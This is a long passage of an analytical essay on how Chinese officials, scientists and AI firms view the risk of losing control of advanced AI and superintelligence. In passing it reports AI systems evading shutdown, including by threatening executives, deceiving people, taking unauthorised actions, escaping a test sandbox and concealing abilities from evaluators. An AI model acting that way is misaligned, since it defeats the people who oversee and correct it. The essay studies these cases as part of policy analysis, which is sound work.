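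The 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, which suggests that officials think AI could cause harm on a very large scale. Besides rescue, the law behind the plan requires the government to prevent emergencies, prepare for them and watch for early signs. If an AI system began copying itself across Chinese data centres, officials could respond much better if they already knew whom to call and who could order the machines off.

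Emergency planning, though, assumes that a hazard such as an earthquake behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, and the model in this example doesn't. The term "AI security incident" is also ambiguous, since it could just as well mean a criminal gang using AI to shut down a hospital.

The joint guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 come closest to addressing loss of control. Reuters reports that developers must improve their ability to discover improper behaviour by an agent, intervene in it, block it and recover from it, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. These are the right abilities to ask for, and the behaviour developers need to discover includes an agent lying about what it has done.

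But an instruction to improve an ability doesn't specify how much is enough. A user will also find it hard to keep the final say when his agent takes hundreds of small steps in the time he needs to read about one, and he will probably approve most of them unread. The guidelines would catch many clumsy failures but would probably do much less about a capable system trying to avoid discovery.

Officials would be right to say that most AI failures today are clumsy and that rules can develop along with the technology. Their confidence is well founded for the AI that most people use, but it becomes much less justified as systems get better at detecting when they are being tested.

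### Political security or technical safety

In a summer 2025 article, Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argued that Western readers assume the word "safety" in Chinese documents refers to their own concerns, when the authorities mainly mean the political security of the Party.

Colville also criticized a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had said it showed a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and international developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville answered that ten of the 17 companies had also helped write the CAC's standards for generative AI, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about them when they signed. He thought the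 standards were a better guide than the pledge to what the signatories meant by safety.

He also asked chatbots from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The answers from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots named no programmes and gave a stock statement that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's answer included some programmes, along with government initiatives and advice about national unity. All three companies had signed the pledge or helped to draft the standards.

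Colville is persuasive about what Chinese companies must do to stay in business. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and technology at Leiden, had reached a similar view in 2024, when he and Arcesati assessed several Chinese texts on AI. Creemers concluded that Beijing put managing risk first, particularly where undesirable content or national security problems threatened the regime's integrity.

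The evidence is a weaker guide to what officials fear. A standard for public chatbots was bound to deal mostly with their answers. The same regulator can censor answers about Xinjiang and also worry about machines that copy themselves, and different departments may handle the two jobs. Colville's chatbot test would have had the same result even if China's leaders were terrified of superintelligence.

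Some later texts are also hard to read as political language. One example is the agent guidelines, which warn of "operational loss of control". Zhou Li went further in *从技术变革到全球治理*, a September 2026 essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club that was carried by a Shanghai news site. Zhou begins from the official premise that AI is a tool created by humans. In a passage that does not concern the Party's hold on power, he then describes laboratory experiments in which advanced models departed from their goals, exploited loopholes, deliberately hid information and, in some cases, tended to evade instructions to shut down. He calls the problem "misaligned goals" (目标错位) and reports with approval that countries are exploring emergency off switches.

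These texts refute the strong claim that "safety" in Chinese is only a polite word for censorship, but they don't show that technical safety has caught up with political security. The content rules have a test bank, a monthly update and a regulator who can refuse a launch, while technical safety has guidelines about improving abilities and an essay. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* concluded that Chen's article, a year after Colville's, still put political security at the centre of Beijing's concerns. If the CAC ever refused to register a model and publicly cited the model's resistance to correction, that would change this assessment far more than another document mentioning 失控 (loss of control).

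### Officials who sound less sure

Chen is also one of the officials who admit that the controls are falling behind. He writes in his article that existing laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms often lag in practice and struggle to restrain AI. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also wants a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, and faster progress on laws for AI research and use. Twenty months earlier, Ding had said at Davos that robust systems were already in place.

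Fu Xiaoqiang, whose think tank has links to the secret services, makes a similar complaint in his November 2026 *Study Times* article. "Technology runs ahead and institutions behind," he writes, in Hoje Macau's Portuguese version, referring to quantum computing and gene editing as well as AI. He says that risks accumulate where there are no rules yet, and that a small incident can set off a disproportionate chain reaction because financial and information systems now depend on one another.

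A cascade is a kind of lost control, since it can spread too fast for anyone to stop. But the incidents Fu imagines are a cyberattack, a piece of false news or a break in a supply chain, none of which requires an AI with its own aims. He also observes that AI makes threats harder to detect, which complicates his plan to use AI to detect them.

Neither man doubts that the state can control AI in principle, but both question whether the state is acting fast enough, and they ask for more of the measures it already uses. Fu wants stronger central leadership by the Party, quicker legislation and less dependence on foreign technology. Both come from the security world, whose institutions tend to gain money and powers when leaders believe there are gaps to fill, so some of their alarm may be meant to secure funding.

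Ding had reason to sound calm because he was speaking to foreign executives whose investment China wanted. Sun was speaking to guests from the United Nations. Chen, by contrast, wrote for the CAC's magazine, Fu for the Party school's newspaper, and CAICT for Chinese industry. In this small sample, officials and state experts sound more confident in front of foreigners than among themselves. What officials write for one another is probably a better guide to how confident they are.

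Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, has much less authority but expresses stronger doubt. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), he argued that scholars were treating AI as an ordinary social risk when they should be planning for its "Chernobyl accident". He recommends safety thresholds, designs for the worst case, and backups that still work after other parts fail, which are measures engineers use when they expect some controls to fail. The comparison is also awkward for anyone who relies on Party leadership to control AI, because Chernobyl happened even though the Soviet state had full authority over its reactor engineers.

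### Confidence in Washington, Brussels and London

Western governments also carry on as if AI will remain controllable, for reasons that differ from Beijing's and from one another's.

In Washington, President Trump has refused to apply the "brakes" that Ding emphasized. When reporters asked him about American laboratories' calls for a coordinated slowdown, he replied, "We're leading China in AI, and frankly I want to keep it that way," according to Hürriyet Daily News. The accord that his administration reached with leading AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary. Trump has said that AI needs only a strong and intelligent president. Chen's first remedy also relies on political leadership, but through a Party that can give companies orders, whereas Trump would prefer not to give such orders.

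The American position may depend less on confidence that AI can be controlled than on fear of losing the race to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away from the United States in AI, "then nothing else would matter", as TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* reports. An official can hold this view without thinking AI is safe, as long as he thinks losing the race would be worse.

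The European Union resembles China more closely than the United States does, because it also sorts risks and writes laws for them. Zhou tells Chinese readers that the EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk and phases in the rules. The EU also places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and those with the most capable models must test them for dangerous abilities and take precautions. These tests are more relevant to loss of control than tests of what a model will say about Taiwan. Still, European regulators have no better way than Chinese ones to detect a model that conceals its abilities.

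Britain relies heavily on a government body to test models for failures. China has a rough counterpart in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of institutions with government backing. Reuters reports that in August 2026 the British AI Security Institute put Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, and the model got around it. K3's weights were already public, so neither Britain nor China could recall the model. A legal launch in China requires registration, so the CAC, the country's internet regulator, had presumably already accepted K3.

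## What Chinese scientists and policy advisers say

In July 2024, Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). His warning differs greatly from the official view of AI as a tool that the Party can regulate.

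Yao is an establishment figure. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Xi Jinping had sent him a letter praising his work a month earlier. Graduates of the elite class he founded at Tsinghua University run some of China's leading AI startups. Several other senior scientists share his fear. Others think such AI is a long way off, and one of the most prominent wants China to pursue it as a national project.

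### Why some of them expect to lose control

In 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and asked why it should be kind to humans when they are not kind to other forms of life (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). He also told the United Nations Security Council that humanity had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans, and might need decades to do so, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the danger of superintelligence.

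When people harm ants, it is usually a side effect of something else, such as building a road. So the comparison with ants works only if the AI has goals of its own that humans could obstruct. Someone who expects engineers to decide an AI's goals has little reason to accept the comparison.

Fang Binxing, a network security scholar at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that if AI systems evolved to the point of defending their "right to survive" and didn't hesitate to harm people in doing so, the result would be disasters for humanity. He did not estimate how likely this was.

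Five years later, in June 2025, Yao cited a reported case of an AI model that had tried to avoid a shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives, according to Daniel Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*. Yao also warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough. By August 2026 there were more cases. Dong Ting, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, opened *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) with British tests in which agents running on American models took 19 unauthorised actions. The tests caused no known harm, and the 19 incidents are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use, but they make Fang's scenario harder to dismiss as science fiction.

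Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who now teaches at Tsinghua, compares AI to nuclear technology. He said in 2023 that, given the choice, humankind might have done better not to discover uranium and radium. Wasil and Durgin correctly present this as a statement about AI, but Zhang Ya-Qin began by saying that "every technology" is like nuclear technology, so on its own the remark could be a general regret about dangerous knowledge. He expressed concern about AI much more clearly by signing the 2023 statement about extinction.

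Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance. He and Yao wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. The paper warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. This agreement between Chinese and Western scientists would be more impressive if each side had reached it separately. But Fang's warning came three years before the paper, and Huang Tiejun's first article on machines that might surpass the human brain came eight years before it.

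Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua veteran who said in 2022 that people had already lost control of rudimentary robots, thinks the problem comes with intelligence itself. People who want intelligent machines "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", he says in Logogram's translation, and have to allow them some freedom and initiative. This is plausible, because an assistant that asks permission before every step saves its user little work. It becomes useful when it chooses the steps itself, and then it may choose some the user would have refused.

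People can keep control of an AI without its complete obedience. A hospital lets its surgeons decide where to cut and can still dismiss them. Letting a machine choose its methods leads to a loss of control only if the machine can use that freedom to resist correction. Zhang Bo's argument therefore also depends on his claim that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and he wants such machines restricted. If he is right, officials who ask for AI that is both highly capable and fully controllable have conflicting goals.

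### The 2021 paper on AGI

Huang, Gao Wen and five colleagues published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2021, before most Chinese officials had any reason to think about the subject. This is the paper that called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion. Its authors trace the danger of AGI to three sources:

- Models that people cannot interpret. If nobody knows how a system reaches its decisions, nobody can be sure what it will do in a new situation.
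- Unreliable algorithms and hardware. A system with perfectly good goals can still fail.
- "Uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram takes this to cover a system that understands its own situation and schemes to evade human control.

Logogram matches these to an older Western list of problems: checking what a system is doing, making it robust, and specifying its goals. The remedies, also familiar, are for researchers to learn more about how AI systems work, align them with human values, keep them under control, and set standards for their design, training and data.

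The details are less convincing. The authors recommend building AGI on "meta-learning", in which a system learns how to learn, because they think this would make the system easier to interpret and help it develop a consciousness like a human's. Logogram objects that a general learning mechanism might be harder to interpret than a set of narrow ones. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors describe consciousness as the thing that gets out of control. They also propose evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions through variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AGI human values. One paragraph later, they call this extremely difficult and conclude that only copying a whole human brain would work.

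The paper is a poor research plan, but it shows that well-connected scientists acknowledged the possibility of catastrophe under their own names more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

### How fast safety has to move

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes what he calls the "AI-45° Law", which holds that each gain in AI's capability should come with an equal gain in its safety. The name refers to the 45-degree line that such progress would follow on a graph of capability against safety. Logogram notes that METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph shortly before Zhou's speech.

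The rule is hard to apply because safety has no unit of measurement, and anyone can get a 45-degree line by choosing the scale. It also doesn't specify where the line starts. If safety starts ten points behind capability and both gain one point a month, safety will still be ten points behind after five years. Zhou complains that safety research lags well behind, so he ought to want a line steeper than 45 degrees until it catches up.

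The paper that introduced the rule also sorts safety methods into three layers. At the bottom, developers train a model to behave roughly as they want. In the middle, people can inspect the model and intervene. At the top, the model reflects on its own actions and keeps improving its understanding of human values. Logogram points out that some of the methods listed, such as reading a model's reasoning from its internal numbers, are still research goals. Zhou has since called for "safe AI", meaning AI designed to be safe rather than made safe afterwards. His laboratory's main model in this line of work, SafeWork-R1, does not obviously differ from other models in its training.

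Huang, now chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed an open letter in 2023 that asked for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. In a 2025 interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which Logogram finds implausible. He then said that the right response to risk was to speed up defences, which doesn't fit very well with his support for a pause. He said one shouldn't blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but build a stronger shield. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen.

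Defences make sense against an enemy who uses AI as a weapon, but it is less clear what they would be if the AI itself were the danger, especially since Huang expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything by about 2045. He may simply hope for more from AI than Yao does. He has described the mission of AGI as guarding and expanding human civilisation, with machines spreading into space while humans watch over the earth.

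### Wanting AGI sooner, or doubting that it is near

Zhu Songchun also compares AI to nuclear weapons, but to stress its importance. He advises the Party and directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which runs a state-backed programme to build AGI. According to a 2024 Economist article republished by Mint, he has argued that AI matters as much as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era push for long-range nuclear weapons. The comparison implies that a country without AGI would be at the mercy of countries that had it, and would have little say over how carefully they built it.

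Yao considers AI a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, and he could argue that a bomb does not choose its own target. But a supporter of Zhu's project could reply that a pause in China would not stop American companies, so it would shrink China's share of the benefits without removing the danger. This is a serious argument, and American supporters of faster development make it about China. Its weakness is that it assumes nobody can persuade the rival to pause as well.

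Zhu has little faith in the technology behind ChatGPT either. In April 2025 he called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" and complained that enthusiasm for large models had pushed basic research aside. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Chinese scientists' doubts that language models are the path to general AI. Scientists with these doubts may still expect general AI to arrive by another path. That would probably allow more time to prepare, but safety methods designed for today's models might not work on whatever replaced them.

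Mei Hong of Peking University, a former president of the China Computer Federation, thinks people promise too much on the basis of isolated successes and ignore the conditions that made them possible. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, said in April 2025 that large models still had a significant gap to close before they could be real tools of production. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told provinces not to rush blindly into AI, which could leave them with overcapacity and bad debts. The economist Wu Xiaoying noted that heavy spending on AI had not yet shown up in productivity.

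Fu calls these people sceptics, but they doubt that AI will repay the investment. None of the remarks he quotes is about superintelligence, though they bear on it indirectly, since a system too unreliable to handle a factory's paperwork seems unlikely to seize power. But Sun spoke fifteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and he may see the gap differently now. An unreliable system can also be dangerous, as Zhang Bo argued about crude robots.

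By the spring of 2026, a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to a summary of its report in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Ranking dangers by how soon they are likely to arrive works badly when protection may take longer to develop than the danger takes to arrive, and Zeng fears that protection may take decades.

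Disagreement over when AGI will arrive explains much of the other disagreement. Sheehan reports that at the 2024 conference in Shanghai where Gao called AGI a distant possibility, Yao and Zhou argued that research should urgently shift towards safety. All three work on AI at the top of the Chinese system, so differences in inside knowledge or political loyalty cannot easily explain why they disagree.

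### What they have signed with foreign colleagues

Chinese scientists have put their names to at least nine joint texts since 2023. Five came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started with Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the first four, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

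The boldest request, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, came from outside the Dialogues, in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025. The institute's newsletter lists Yao and Peng Zhang, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu, among the signatories. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Zhang Ya-Qin also signed.

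| Date | Text | Chinese scientists and advisers | What it asked for | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter on a pause | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi | A six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4 | Logogram, MIRI |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | Treating the risk of extinction as a global priority | Center for AI Safety |
| October 2023 | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan | A third of big companies' AI research budgets for safety | Sheehan |
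| October 2023 | First Dialogue, near Oxford | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang HongJiang | At least a third of AI research spending for safety; red lines that trigger the shutdown of a system and all its copies | Wasil and Durgin |
| March 2024 | Second Dialogue, Beijing | The same four, with Xue, Huang and Fu Ying | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself unaided, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
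| September 2024 | Third Dialogue, Venice | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zeng, Fu Ying | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and money for safety research and verification | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
| July 2025 | Fourth Dialogue, Shanghai | Yao, Zhou Bowen, Xue, Fu Ying | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, global red lines that outsiders can verify, and AI that is safe by design | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
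| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Future of Life Institute, Asia Business Daily |
| April 2026 | Fifth Dialogue, London | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Joint action by states against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse | Tsinghua University |

A dozen scientists signed these nine texts, a few of them repeatedly, so the texts are only limited evidence of how widely other Chinese scientists share their views.

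Their requests did change. The Beijing red lines describe abilities that could lead to a loss of control, and the Venice statement would have required developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross them, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains. By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories thought that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The London declaration is mostly about misuse of AI. It warns that within a year attackers with little skill will have some of the cyber abilities of a state, and it mentions loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead.

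The change in focus probably came about because the danger from hackers had become urgent, and because governments find it easier to cooperate against hackers than against a hypothetical machine. Discussion of the older subject continued. That summer, Zhou, Xue and Bengio all spoke at a forum in Shanghai whose subjects included recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

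The superintelligence statement is the most informative of the nine about its signatories' beliefs. Beijing approves of international cooperation, so a professor risks little by signing a call for more of it. No Chinese leader has proposed banning superintelligence, so Yao had no official line to follow when he asked for a ban. The second condition is also unusual for a Chinese scientist to endorse, since it would give the public a veto over a strategic technology. The statement does not specify which public's support is needed or who would measure it.

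### How their advice reaches the leadership

The most direct channel to China's leaders is a lecture to the Politburo, like the one Gao gave in 2018. That was three years before his paper on AGI, so it shows that he had access to the leaders, but not that he frightened them. Such lectures also cover many topics. One lecture to top officials, translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, goes back to the 1956 meeting in America where the field got its name, and ends with China's position in AI, its problems and possible solutions.

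The influence of expert committees is easier to trace. In one of the best examples of scientists' wording reaching the top leadership, Xi adopted a phrase, "always under human control", that came from the committee Xue chairs and Zeng sits on.

Zhou chairs an official group that works on AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and at the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". One of his vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and another from the national centre that evaluates information technology security. Days after the meeting, the national committee on cybersecurity standards published its priorities for the year. They included safety for AI agents, which is relevant to loss of control, as well as chatbots that imitate people and the protection of personal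 data.

After the Dialogues' meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. The organisers report that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", though officials generally do at such meetings.

Yao, Xue, Zeng and others launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris in February 2025. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the association's public champion, called it China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes in other countries. At the launch, the association circulated a proposal for early warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be difficult to control.

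The association's stated aims were therefore closer to Yao's fears than those of some of its counterparts in democracies. But in June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for it, while Britain's institute had over 100 people and £50 million a year. The association tests no models itself, though some of its members do. Its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

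Singer and colleagues conclude that the founders are sincerely worried and that the government probably backed them mainly to get a place in international discussions. Both can be true, because a scientist who wants to warn the leadership may find it useful to run the body that represents China abroad, even if the leadership only wanted a representative.

### Whether the worried scientists gained ground

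The Economist claimed in 2024 that China's "doomers", the people who think uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity, were increasingly influential. There was a fair amount of evidence for this. Shortly after the Beijing Dialogue, party leaders held study sessions on the risks of AI and how to control them. A state science fund had begun to pay for research on aligning AI with human values, and the Third Plenum had called for AI safety oversight. Xi had also sent Yao that letter, and a study guide for officials, which Xi is said to have edited himself, told them to abandon growth that sacrifices safety.

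Most of this evidence is about timing. The study sessions followed the Dialogue, but they also followed a year of worldwide attention to ChatGPT. The letter praised Yao's scientific work, and nobody has reported that it mentioned his warnings. The same article describes more powerful opponents. The science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development, most security officials thought falling behind America was the bigger risk, and a national AI law had dropped off the year's agenda because the ministries disagreed.

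Events in the two years since then support a limited version of the claim, because the worried scientists have influenced what Chinese leaders say much more than what Chinese developers must do. The scientists got their association, Zhou got his standards group, and Xi mentioned loss of control in his Shanghai speech. Even so, Rebecca Arcesati wrote in the DigiChina forum that it was unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI the way international safety researchers do. The AI law was still in preparation a month later.

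The scientists may also have had less influence than it seems. China's leaders might have started to talk about loss of control without the scientists' help after watching American AI agents break out of their tests in 2026. By then, the scientists had made the subject respectable and supplied the vocabulary.

### How many scientists agree with them

Wasil and Durgin made the most direct comparison of what Chinese and American experts say in public. Durgin, who reads Chinese, searched for the usual term for AGI, then took further search terms from the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured senior academics, government officials and people who advise them, and used a similar method for the United States. They found experts in both countries who worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. Unlike the American material, the Chinese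 material also dealt with content that violates socialist values.

The method cannot show how common any of these views is. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate about whether the risks are real. Such a search would turn up much the same quotations whether 5 per cent or 95 per cent of Chinese AI scientists feared losing control. To measure how common the fear is, a researcher would have to choose the scientists first and then record what each of them thinks, including those who have never mentioned the subject.

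Wasil and Durgin acknowledge this and call their findings illustrative. They also describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an "influential minority", which may well be right, but their search could not establish it. The American half of their comparison relies on testimony to Congress, where witnesses come to make a case, and one of its main witnesses, Bengio, works in Montreal rather than the United States.

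MIRI's memo has the same problem to a greater degree, because MIRI collected promising signals from China to argue that an agreement is possible. Fu's collection of quotations is skewed the other way, towards sceptics. He writes that scepticism is the prevailing consensus in China, and a reader who saw only his quotations would believe him.

Fu reports that most experts in Zeng and Sun's survey, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), had negative attitudes to the development of large language models. But scientists could have answered that way because they think these models are useless or because they think they are deadly, so the figure can't support one camp against the other. Fu also notes that the survey came out before China had released its first AI chatbot.

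The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* has a clearer sample, 1,028 students split almost evenly between Tsinghua and Peking University. They were not yet researchers or advisers, though some will be. 85.3 per cent agreed that the government should regulate AI, but that could reflect worries about privacy or jobs as easily as a fear of losing control.

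Research output gives a rough idea of how many Chinese scientists are working on AI safety. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over about six months, and found that 11 research groups had written a substantial portion of them. Some of the papers tested language models for signs of power-seeking and self-awareness. Sheehan adds that universities did most of the research in this period and that leading Chinese companies published relatively little, unlike their American rivals.

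As another measure, a reader of Logogram searched a map of the world's scientific literature for clusters of AI safety research in which more than a tenth of the papers were Chinese, and found eight. Most were about protecting models from hostile inputs, explaining their outputs, or training them to avoid unsafe actions. Such work is useful for self-driving cars, and some of it may one day help with a superintelligence, but scientists can do it without ever considering whether Yao is right.

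## What Chinese AI companies say about superintelligence

Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), the chief executive of Alibaba, told his company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty (确定性事件) but only a starting point. He said the goal beyond it was artificial superintelligence (ASI, 超级人工智能), which would improve itself and surpass people. The newsletter High Capacity considered this perhaps the most striking of the Chinese executives' statements on AGI that it had collected. According to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), which summarises an NBC News report, Alibaba's embrace of superintelligence challenged a common belief that China cares only about practical uses of AI.

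A month later, Andrew Yao signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Wu wanted to build. Both men take superintelligence seriously, but most leaders of Chinese AI companies have said less about it than either has.

### What the companies mean by AGI

Zhang Peng (张鹏), the head of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said on a podcast that his company's original goal was "to explore what AGI ultimately is" (探索AGI到底是什么). Yang Zhilin (杨植麟) says he named his company Moonshot because he wanted a "moonshot" mission to reach AGI. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian's essay for ChinaTalk, reports that Yan Junjie (闫俊杰) of MiniMax thinks AGI must by nature be multimodal, meaning able to work with images and sound as well as text. It also reports that Liang Wenfeng (梁文峰) of DeepSeek acknowledged in 2025 that his lab had bet on three routes to AGI: mathematics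 and code, natural language, and multimodality.

Not everyone in the industry believes them. In *Topology of "China AI"*, a 2025 interview, an anonymous engineer at one of China's largest technology companies could name only Liang as truly committed to AGI. The interviewer, who used AGI to mean superintelligence, thought that other founders probably used the word for the prestige and government subsidies it brings. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that competes on efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

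One engineer can't know what other founders think, but he trusted Liang because DeepSeek's engineering choices follow from Liang's beliefs about AGI. Liang believes that AGI must be "sparse" like the brain, which does a great deal with very little energy.

Elsewhere, the term "AGI" has come to be used loosely. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examined "Way to AGI", a community website that had attracted over two million visitors by September 2025. The site mostly teaches people to make simple chatbots and sell them. Three of the 129 foreign information sources it recommends are explicitly about AGI. Two of its hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept, both by the same writer, who began to consider who might monopolise the technology but gave up because he saw "no point simply talking about this problem".

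Hobbyists write the wiki, and many of them are worried about their jobs, so it isn't good evidence of what Liang or Wu believes. But it does suggest that a founder who mentions AGI to investors may mean very little by it.

### Expecting AGI without expecting superintelligence

Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several Western experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Jacques Thibodeau, who posts as jacquesthibs, revised this claim in November 2026. His impression was that Chinese AI companies are, or are becoming, "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled".

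Expecting AGI leads to different worries than expecting superintelligence. A company that expects AGI has to think about unemployment, misuse and what its competitors will do, but it can still imagine competent people catching a system that misbehaves. That is much harder to imagine with superintelligence. An executive can therefore sincerely pursue AGI and still regard Yao's warning about elimination as science fiction.

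Anyone who believes in recursive self-improvement will find it hard to hold the first belief without the second, unless they have a reason to think progress would stall at about the human level. In the same post, jacquesthibs reports that Chinese lab leaders now discuss recursive self-improvement openly, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls it "a very plain idea". The scientist may mean that it is obvious, or that it is ordinary engineering. Someone who sees it as ordinary engineering may not expect it to lead to superintelligence.

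The impression is one observer's judgement, and jacquesthibs adds that opinion could shift quickly. Wu's speech is direct evidence against the impression, at least for Alibaba. Zhang Peng's signature on the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which Yao also signed, is also direct evidence against it. Zhang would have had little reason to sign if he thought superintelligence was a fantasy, although signing a statement takes little effort.

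Some employees also expect AI to surpass them. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities, partly translated in Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him at it within a year. But he dreads a future in which a few companies own the best AI and a tiny minority achieves something like "machine ascension" while everyone else makes do with feeble systems. In that future, a very small number of people would still control AI. His post fits jacquesthibs's impression better than Wu's speech does, because it describes powerful AI but not AI that acts for itself.

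### A loop that runs through the physical world

Many Chinese researchers do have a reason to expect slower progress. In Qian's account of their thinking, AI improves itself by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng described the process shortly before Zhipu's stock market listing:

1. Developers build a "brain" that handles language and images.
2. It uses a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action.
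3. They give it "hands and feet", so that it can act and see what really happens.
4. The result returns as a training signal, the model changes, and the process repeats.

Wu justifies the third step by arguing that an AI that learns only from existing data will eventually run out of things to learn, because that data, however vast, contains only what people have already expressed.

American laboratories mostly hope to automate writing code and the research itself. A program can test a thousand versions of another program overnight, whereas a robot learning to stack boxes has to practise in real time, and someone has to repair it when it breaks. Chinese local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise tasks, but these camps still produce very few experiments by the standards of software. Qian concludes that the Chinese loop is "far slower to close" than the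 American one.

A slower loop would give people more time to notice and correct bad behaviour. The outcome would not necessarily be safer, since an AI that could run factories and repair machines would need people less than one confined to a data centre. A very good world model would also let the AI do much of its practice in simulation, at software speed.

Qian suspects that the theory partly reflects China's shortage of advanced chips and abundance of factories, which give Chinese researchers an incentive to believe that robots matter more than computing power. American laboratories have the opposite incentive. Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London with no obvious stake in Chinese robots, makes an argument similar to the Chinese researchers'. He says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve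 its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

Not all Chinese companies follow this path. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and Zhipu treats coding agents as central even though Zhang Peng has talked about hands and feet.

### The loop that Zhipu has started

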